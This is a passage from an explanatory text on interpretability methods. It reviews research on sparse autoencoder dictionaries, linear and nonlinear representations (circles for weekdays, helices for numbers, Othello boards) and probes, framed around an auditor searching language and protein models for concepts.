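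The researchers repeated the comparison with larger dictionaries, up to 12,288 features, and found new features at each step. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were smaller than those for Claude. But Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger dictionaries. Their dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million features had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the one with 1 million.

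### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same activations, can differ a great deal. SAE training starts from random numbers, which are set by a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds and paired their features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

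Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

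Many of the unmatched features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. An auditor who had trained only the second dictionary might have concluded that the same network had no concept of these citations.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that dictionaries can be much more consistent if researchers choose the design and settings carefully. Paired features in their TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M had an average similarity of about 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of features were shared in Paulo and Belrose's sense. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, a looser standard than 0.7. Song and colleagues had also picked the settings that gave the highest consistency.

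The results were again much worse for rare features. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active group of features and 0.51 for the least active. An auditor looking for a rare feature can therefore take little reassurance from a high overall figure.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also defends SAEs, arguing that the features that vary between seeds matter less. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and parts of words. Deleting them did little harm to reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable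 features as stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lay in much the same region of activation space. Each dictionary seems to divide this region differently, which would help explain why they disagree. But an auditor may still be unable to find a particular direction, because a dictionary can cover the region without containing that direction. And an average over ordinary text can't show that a feature is unimportant for a rare ability, because the network would hardly ever use that ability on such text.

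One remedy is to pool dictionaries from several seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did to build more stable dictionaries without losing reconstruction quality. Pooling works best for features that are already fairly stable. If a feature has a 50% chance of appearing in each dictionary, independently, five dictionaries will all miss it only 3% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will all miss it 77% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the features that reappeared most often, but an auditor looking for rare concepts should keep the others as well.

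Changes to the SAE itself have had mixed results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lets features take negative strengths, so one feature can represent two opposite directions. This raised the average similarity between dictionaries for Pythia 160M from 0.81 to 0.87. A version with a more powerful encoder reached 0.999 on artificial data but only 0.80 on Pythia, slightly below the standard design.

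They also matched the features of two standard TopK dictionaries and compared which were active on the same input. Only about 40% of the features active in either dictionary were active in both. Allowing negative strengths raised this to 63%. Two auditors with similar dictionaries could therefore still disagree about which features a given enzyme activates.

More training data helps too, though the usual measures of quality, such as reconstruction error, may not show that a dictionary's features are still changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a run on 500 million word fragments. With 5 million fragments, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, but only 2% of the features closely matched a feature from that run. With 50 million, 29% did.

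### The unexplained remainder

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and researchers call the part it fails to explain "dark matter". If this were random noise, an auditor could ignore it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much structure it has by fitting a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the original activation, then checking the formula on held-out activations.

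The formula predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a linear formula accounted for 70 to 95% of its variance in most cases. The work covered published dictionaries for two Gemma models and one Llama model.

Missing features would produce this kind of pattern. If the network encodes a concept along a direction that the dictionary lacks, the concept's contribution ends up in the error, as it did for the membrane residue when the membrane feature was deleted. A linear formula can recover some of that contribution from the activation. However, the size of the predictable half doesn't directly measure how many features are missing. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends for Gemma 2 9B to larger dictionaries, some of the linearly predictable error remained,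 however large the dictionary.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. New SAEs reconstructed this part less well than the predictable part and learned features from it that were harder to interpret, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered linear features. But it still affects the model's output, since removing either part from the activations harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

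Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same passages as smaller ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a larger dictionary will fill the gaps in a smaller one, even though the larger one has a lower average error.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The auditor can't inspect the network's true features, so a test that certifies a dictionary as good would help. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues checked four common tests by applying them to SAEs with random parts. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

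The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on all four tests. Besides the label scores, these included:

- **Reconstruction:** it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE.
- **Detecting a concept with one feature:** its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.72.
- **Editing facts:** it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, when the researchers changed features to make the model place Paris in Japan, say, while leaving other facts about Paris alone.

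This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, which is a lot in a space of thousands of dimensions. The versions with completely fixed parts explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, so training clearly adds something. But a dictionary that had to stay near random directions scored about the same on the tests as one that was free to find the network's directions, so a good score doesn't support the recovery premise. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

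### The data used to train the dictionary

A dictionary can also lack a feature because its training data rarely activated it. The clearest example is refusal, which chat models learn as a response to harmful requests. Researchers had found that in many of these models refusal depends on a single direction, which they can compute by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover this direction in a small chat model. Dictionaries trained on general text failed to break it down into a few interpretable features, but dictionaries trained on chat conversations did much better.

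This case isolates the recovery premise better than the London boroughs example does, because the model could refuse and the researchers already knew which direction was involved. An auditor with only the general-text dictionary could have wrongly concluded that the model had no representation of refusal.

The source of the text may also affect how consistent dictionaries are. Cho and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that dictionaries agreed better across seeds when trained on text that the model had generated itself. Ghosh and colleagues varied which activations they selected while keeping the amount the same. Choosing activations as different from one another as possible gave better label scores than random choice in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The best selection may therefore depend on the purpose.

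The protein auditor therefore needs to check what the dictionary was trained on before interpreting its gaps. If the training set contained few enzymes of the relevant kind, the dictionary may lack an active-site feature for that reason alone. Retraining the dictionary with more of those enzymes is an easy way to test this, since the protein model itself stays unchanged.

### Comparison with linear probes

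An auditor with labelled examples can look for a direction without a dictionary by training a linear probe. This is a fairly direct check on recovery, because if a probe can detect a concept in the activations and no feature can, the dictionary has missed something. Chanin and colleagues made this comparison for the first letters of words. They trained a probe for each letter and chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to it. None of the SAEs matched the probes' average performance. Features in sparser dictionaries tended to be rarely wrong but miss many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries tended to miss fewer words but be wrong more often.

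First letters might be an unusually hard case for SAEs, since thousands of common words can absorb them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 classification tasks to compare classifiers trained on SAE features with ordinary methods applied to the raw activations. They included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few labelled examples, incorrect labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

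The SAE-based classifiers performed best on some individual tasks, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. The classifiers could also combine several features, which is easier than finding one feature that matches the whole concept, as some auditors need to do.

This fits Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better at discovering concepts than at detecting ones chosen beforehand. As with Evo2, a successful probe is evidence of a representation, not of a capability.

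## Concepts spread over several features or along a curve

A dictionary that lacks a feature for New York City might have one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. New York City activates both, and hardly anywhere else does. (Buffalo might, in which case a third feature has to tell them apart.)

An auditor who scores features one at a time would miss this. Suppose a collection of texts mentions New York City 100 times, other large non-capital cities 400 times and other places in New York State 300 times. As a detector of New York City, the large-city feature has a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33, and the New York State feature has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Both F1 scores are below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the auditor would list the city as absent, although the two features together detect it perfectly.

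Whether this breaks the form premise, that a represented concept takes the form of a single direction, depends on details such as how strongly each property is active. Let $c$ be the direction for large non-capital cities and $s$ the direction for New York State, both of length 1 and perpendicular. If each property always has strength 1, a reading along $c + s$ gives 2 for New York City and 1 for Los Angeles or Albany, so a linear probe with a threshold of 1.5 would work. But if Los Angeles activates the large-city direction with strength 2, it also scores 2, and this probe fails. A single direction may therefore pick out New York City in favourable cases, even though neither the network nor the dictionary has one dedicated to it.

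A network can represent many specific things by combining features, without having a separate direction for each thing. A hundred features, for example, form 4,950 different pairs.

Some evidence suggests that language models build answers this way. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups SAE features that are active together on a handful of prompts about countries and their properties. Some groups stand for a country and others for a relation (in "the capital of France", the relation is "capital of"). Amplifying a group pushed the model towards an answer that matched the group but was wrong for the prompt. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together produced an answer that combined the two.

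### Why a dictionary prefers parts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that networks build their representations from basic features, which they call atoms, with one direction each. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for very few words. The single word "sidewalktree" would describe the usual view concisely, but describing a tree on its own would require adding another word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become more useful.

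A more general theorem applies when every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms and the inputs include every combination of $K$ atoms at many different strengths. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must then use at least $2K$ features on some input. A further theorem shows that dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms recover the most common ones if the level of sparsity is right.

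In tests on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, the largest of which had 131,072. Some general features disappeared as dictionaries grew but returned in even larger ones, which suggests that splitting and absorption may sometimes be problems of medium-sized dictionaries.

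The theory supports the form premise for atoms. If it is right, a compound such as "tree beside a sidewalk" should have no feature of its own in a good dictionary. But the theory doesn't help the auditor much, because they can't tell in advance whether a protein model represents "active site" as an atom or as a compound of, say, a type of amino acid, a kind of pocket and an enzyme family.

### Concentration and content

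Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, measured how thinly an SAE spreads its information about protein concepts. They compared SAE features with the units of a very different network, a diffusion model trained to generate realistic ESM-2 activations. Training mixes a real activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon,$$

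and the network learns to predict $\epsilon - h$ from the mixture and the noise level $t$. By following these predictions backwards from pure noise, it produces a new activation. Nothing in the procedure requires sparsity or single directions. Hinjos and Urcelay call the network's internal units meta-neurons.

They tested 110 Swiss-Prot concepts on two sizes of ESM-2, using the SAEs that Simon and Zou released. For each concept, they shortlisted 512 units of each kind, fitted a simple classifier to each unit and kept the one that did best in cross-validation on the training proteins. They scored that unit on other proteins. The residues without the concept came from the same proteins as those with it, so a unit couldn't succeed by recognising the protein family. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random residue with the concept ranks above a random residue without it (0.5 is chance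 and 1 is perfect).

| Best single unit | All concepts, 8M model | All concepts, 650M model | Active sites, 8M model | Active sites, 650M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.733 | 0.775 |
| SAE feature | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| ESM-2 neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.704 | 0.665 |
| One entry of the activation | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.721 | 0.718 |

The best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of the 110 concepts in the smaller model and on 105 in the larger one. For active sites, the best SAE feature did worst of the four kinds of unit in both models, worse even than a single raw number from the activation.

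The SAE could have done worse than the meta-neuron because its dictionary lacks information that the meta-neuron has, or because it spreads the same information across many features. Hinjos and Urcelay ran two tests to distinguish these explanations.

They first tried to predict each winning meta-neuron from all 10,240 SAE features with a linear formula. The formula explained a median of 76% of the variance in the smaller model and 73% in the larger one. They then trained classifiers on 2, 5, 10 or 20 SAE features and recorded the smallest number of features needed to match the meta-neuron's score.

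| SAE features needed | 8M model (104 concepts) | 650M model (105 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| No match with up to 20 | 10 | 4 |

In the smaller model, the SAE's best single feature did worse than the comparison method on 104 concepts. Using up to 20 features together closed the gap on 94 of them, so most of the SAE's disadvantage came from concepts being spread over several features.

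Even the ten failures are weak evidence of missing content. Half of them fell short by 0.0035 or less. One of the ten was disulfide bonds. The linear formula over the whole dictionary explained 96% of that meta-neuron's variance, so the dictionary had nearly all of the information, but no set of 20 chosen features had enough of it.

The largest gap, 0.171, was for active-site residues that accept a proton. The meta-neuron scored 0.803 on these, so the joint classifier scored about 0.63, lower than the best single SAE feature at 0.715. This can happen because Hinjos and Urcelay picked the features for the joint test by the difference in their average activation, but the single feature by its cross-validation score. The dictionary therefore contains more information about these sites than the joint test extracted. Hinjos and Urcelay also don't interpret the gap as evidence that the dictionary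 can't represent the concept, since the gap for this concept was not the largest in the other model.

One reason for caution is that the diffusion model for the smaller ESM-2 has 80 million parameters, ten times as many as ESM-2, so a meta-neuron could in principle compute something that ESM-2 never does. This is unlikely to explain most of the results, given the high linear predictability. AUC is also a lenient measure for rare concepts. If one residue in 1,000 is an active site, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about ten false alarms for every real site. Hinjos and Urcelay did not calculate F1 scores for the full set of concepts. On ten properties of whole proteins, such as hydrophobicity, the meta-neurons led in the smaller model but not in the larger one.

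They also used the diffusion model to edit proteins. Adding a direction for hydrophobicity, charge or instability changed the property much more effectively when the diffusion model first moved the altered activation back towards realistic values, but the resulting proteins were predicted to fold poorly. Forcing a single SAE feature to a high value worked consistently only for helices. The zinc-finger feature detected zinc fingers very well (F1 of 0.907), but forcing it on never produced a complete one. Hinjos and Urcelay point out that the intervention changes which amino acids are likely at each position, whereas a zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines in the right arrangement.

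### Days of the week on a circle

A set of features can also be the pieces of one continuous shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a representation really needs more than one dimension. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

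- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
- The groups are not active at the same time. Dog breeds are an example, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the representation is irreducible. Points spread around a circle are the standard example. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.62, the vertical one must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. Real activations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come.

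The days of the week fit naturally on a circle. Number them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $n$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right).$$

Monday is then at $(1, 0)$, Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$, Friday at $(-0.90, -0.43)$ and Sunday at $(0.62, -0.78)$. Moving $m$ days ahead means rotating the point by $m$ sevenths of a full turn:

$$x' = x\cos\frac{2\pi m}{7} - y\sin\frac{2\pi m}{7}, \qquad y' = x\sin\frac{2\pi m}{7} + y\cos\frac{2\pi m}{7}$$

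Moving forward three days is a rotation with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. Starting from Friday, this gives $x' = 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.00$ and $y' = -0.39 + 0.39 = 0$, which is Monday. Addition on the circle is automatically modulo 7, whereas on a straight line Friday plus three would be day 7, and the network would need an extra step to get back to day 0.

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. To test whether models use these circles, they asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the 144 month questions, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143.

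The researchers then replaced the point for the day in the question with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. When they gave the model phrases such as "very late on Monday", the representation moved towards Tuesday, so points between the days are meaningful too.

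GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about what it would get by guessing. So a model can have a representation without the capability that would use it.

An SAE splits the circle into several features rather than returning it as one. A few features along the axes could cover the circle, but most days would then need two of them. Tuesday would have strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, with a sparsity penalty of $1.40\lambda$. A feature pointing straight at Tuesday has a penalty of only $\lambda$, so training favours a separate feature for each day. These single-day features also work well as detectors. Along Monday's direction, Monday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold between the two picks out Monday.

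An auditor who searches for a "Monday" feature will probably find one. To count days, though, the model needs to track the position in the week. If the auditor searches for a single feature that does this, they will find several separate day features and may not see that they form a cycle.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models seem to add ordinary numbers in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the representation of a number $a$ as a combination of nine functions, namely $a$ itself and

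$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The linear part combined with one of the circles traces a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 is seven tenths of the way round, as is every other number ending in 7. To add 25, the model rotates it by another five tenths, to two tenths, the position for numbers ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, the same sum ends at 62 hundredths, and the two positions together give the answer, 62.

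To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted a representation of the right one. Inserting the real activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. A helix fitted to the activations raised it by 7.21, while the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect. In three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than those nine directions, so these models probably represent numbers in additional ways.

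An SAE trained on such activations should split the circles into several features, much as it splits the days of the week. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier example from Gould and colleagues, who found features that respond to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 10. An auditor looking for a feature for numerical size may take an "ends in 7" feature to be about spelling.

### Counting characters in a line

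*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of an SAE-like dictionary dividing up a curve. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape of any dimension.) The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters so far, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. It receives only word fragments and has to learn their lengths.

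Gurnee and colleagues found that the character count lies along a twisting curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear formula can predict it from early activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.985). They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages.

A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable at a similar strength. Along a single direction, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range of strengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would make the counts easy to tell apart but would take 150 dimensions.

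The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. The model has another curve for line width, and some of its attention heads (components that move information between positions) rotate one curve to line up with the other. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between matching points is about 0.25 at most. Afterwards, it is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near.

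In a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together, the ten closely reproduced the average activations for all 150 counts. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional space with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line.

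The team saw dozens of features that seemed related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by looking at the text that activated each one most strongly. The differences became clear only when they ran the model on artificial texts with known line widths and plotted each feature's activity against the character count. An auditor relying on automatic labels would probably have found ten vague features about newlines and no feature for counting characters.

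### Whether a curve is still linear

Some researchers would say none of this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah replies to the work on circles by separating two claims that earlier writing, including his own, had conflated. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other, which he considers much more important, is that features behave linearly, so their vectors can be added and scaled.

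A circle can satisfy the broader definition. A longer Tuesday vector represents Tuesday more strongly, and the network can add it to the vectors for other properties. Every point on the circle then has its own direction, so the circle is "an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features". Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, because each lies in a flat plane.

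This reply seems right about the auditor's mistake. The form premise may hold for "Monday" or "about 45 characters" but fail for the day of the week or the character count. When it fails this way, the dictionary still contains plenty of evidence of the concept, but the auditor misses it by looking for one feature at a time.

Searching over combinations of features, though, raises the risk of matching a concept by luck, since a dictionary of 10,240 features has about 52 million pairs. Choosing and weighting the right features also takes labelled examples, which would be enough to train a linear probe. The more features the search combines, the less the dictionary adds beyond such a probe.

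### Searching for groups of features

Engels and colleagues found their circles by searching automatically for groups of features. They clustered the features of existing dictionaries by how similar their directions were, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and tested the result for irreducibility. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

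The clusters also captured something the model uses. The researchers changed the day's position within the plane of the weekday cluster in Mistral's layer 8. At that layer, this worked somewhat less well than using a circle fitted directly to labeled activations. Two layers earlier, the cluster's plane still worked well, but the fitted circle had almost no effect.

An auditor would want to group features both by direction and by whether they are active together. Similar directions are a good clue that features are pieces of the same curve, but they are less useful for finding the parts of a compound concept. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York State" may point in unrelated directions, so clustering by direction would not group them. Grouping features that are active together, as in the work on countries and relations, should find them. However, that method could miss pieces of a curve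 that are far apart, because a line can't have 20 and 120 characters at the same time.

Hinjos and Urcelay's diffusion model learns the overall shape of the activations without first dividing them into directions. So far they have interpreted its units only one at a time, by comparing them with existing annotations, and they leave the local geometry of that shape to future work. Gurnee and colleagues needed their dictionary features to discover what to look for, then worked out the curve by hand. They call for methods that detect such shapes automatically.

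Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable circles. There may not be many, or their method may miss shapes with more than two dimensions. So a search that finds no groups is not strong evidence that none exist, either.

Someone auditing a protein model can use the procedure that worked for line breaks and plot every feature against a known quantity as it varies. Position around an alpha helix is an obvious candidate for a circular representation because the helix completes a turn about every 3.6 residues. For active sites, the auditor could try distance from the catalytic residue. If several features rise and fall in turn as that distance grows, the model tracks the site even though no single feature matches the annotation.

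## Concepts encoded nonlinearly

The form premise is that each concept has a single direction and that a linear readout can recover it. Weekdays and character counts violate only the first part, since their representations lie on curves but linear readouts can still recover them. The second part can also fail, and then even a linear probe misses the concept.

A linear readout of a yes-or-no concept is a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for every activation $h$ in which the concept is present, and zero or negative for every other activation. A network encodes the concept nonlinearly if no such $w$ and $b$ exist but some other function $g(h)$ separates the activations in the same way.

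Suppose an activation has two entries, each of which is 1 if a certain property is present and 0 if not, and let the concept be "exactly one of the two properties". A linear readout must be positive at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. It must not be positive at $(0,0)$, so $b \le 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0,$$

so the readout is also positive at $(1,1)$, where the concept is absent. The function $g(h) = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_1h_2$ gets all four cases right because it can multiply.

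But "some other function" must be limited in power. Otherwise, a layer that only copied a protein's amino-acid sequence would count as encoding active sites, since a powerful enough $g$ could predict them from the sequence.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

The clearest example of nonlinear encoding comes from small networks trained on a simple task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and stores all its information about earlier symbols in one activation vector, the hidden state.

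The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions. To test this, they ran a network on two sequences and moved the part of the hidden state thought to hold the third symbol from one run to the other. If the guess was right, the network should then repeat the sequence with a different third symbol. They also tried swapping pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both swaps worked in large networks but failed in the smallest.

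| Entries in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear swap, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear swap, pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks encoded position through their gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the hidden state. The gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. A symbol had the same direction wherever it occurred, and its size depended on its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

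A version with two symbols and one dimension shows why linear readouts fail. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and store the first symbol at full size and the second at 0.4 of it:

| Sequence | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The sign gives the first symbol. But the second symbol alternates between A and B along the line, so no single threshold can separate A from B. To read the second symbol, the network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution and check the sign of the remainder. The small networks could do this because they received each symbol they produced as their next input.

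To edit an onion, the researchers learned a vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, then replaced one symbol with another:

$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

The bottom row of the first table shows how often this worked. Switching off the exponential part of the scale reduced accuracy to 21%.

Probes gave a similar result. For the network with 64 entries, a linear probe scored 1% and a general-purpose nonlinear probe only 4%, while a probe designed to remove one symbol at a time scored 97%. So a nonlinear probe can also miss a concept if the probe has the wrong form. The network's size doesn't explain these failures, because the linear probe scored 89% on networks of the same size trained without feeding their outputs back in.

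A dictionary trained on an onion network might have a feature for each symbol, with a strength that combines all the positions where the symbol occurs. An auditor looking for a "third symbol is A" feature would then find none, even though the network repeats third symbols correctly.

This is a limited counterexample to the claim that networks encode everything linearly. The smallest networks had to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position in 48 or 64 dimensions, while the larger ones had room for linear encodings and used them. An onion encoding also suits only tasks in which the network reads its memory in a fixed order. The magnitude swap worked in the large networks too, even though they used linear encodings, probably because their gates also close in sequence. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the encoding the edit assumes.

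### The Othello board

The best-known claim of a nonlinear encoding turned out to depend on the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million Othello games, each a list of random legal moves. The input to the model, Othello-GPT, never included the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

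| Lowest error in any layer | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The nonlinear probes suggested that the model represented the board accurately, whereas someone with only the linear probes might have concluded that it did not. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

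A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", taking the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. With the old labels, a linear probe had reached 75% and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

Colour has the same structure as the "exactly one" concept above. A disc is white if it belongs to the opponent or it is White's turn, but not both. Only a nonlinear probe can combine these two facts. The linear probe's score of 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time.

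Nanda and colleagues then repeated the editing experiment by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations. The model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear method and 2.72 with no edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports linear board representations with causal effects in smaller Othello models.

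The linear probes' failure was thus poor evidence that the network didn't represent the board, and the nonlinear probes' success was poor evidence that the encoding was nonlinear. Whether an encoding counts as linear depends on which concept is being looked for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that tracks the squared distance between two objects to compute gravity. This neuron encodes squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly.

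### Maps that can fit anything

One response would be to use more powerful probes to avoid missing concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with this approach, using a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers train an invertible function, called an alignment map, to re-express the activations so that some of the new coordinates hold one of the algorithm's variables. They replace the values of those coordinates with the values from a run on another input, convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The linear swaps on the recurrent networks were a test of this kind.

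Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.

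Roughly speaking, if every input leaves a distinct trace, a powerful enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do and set an activation that makes the network do the same. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from data, so the researchers tested this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map matched almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps,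 the quality of the match followed the model's performance much more closely.

Another experiment used small networks whose algorithm the researchers knew because they had trained it in. Two formulas always give the same answer:

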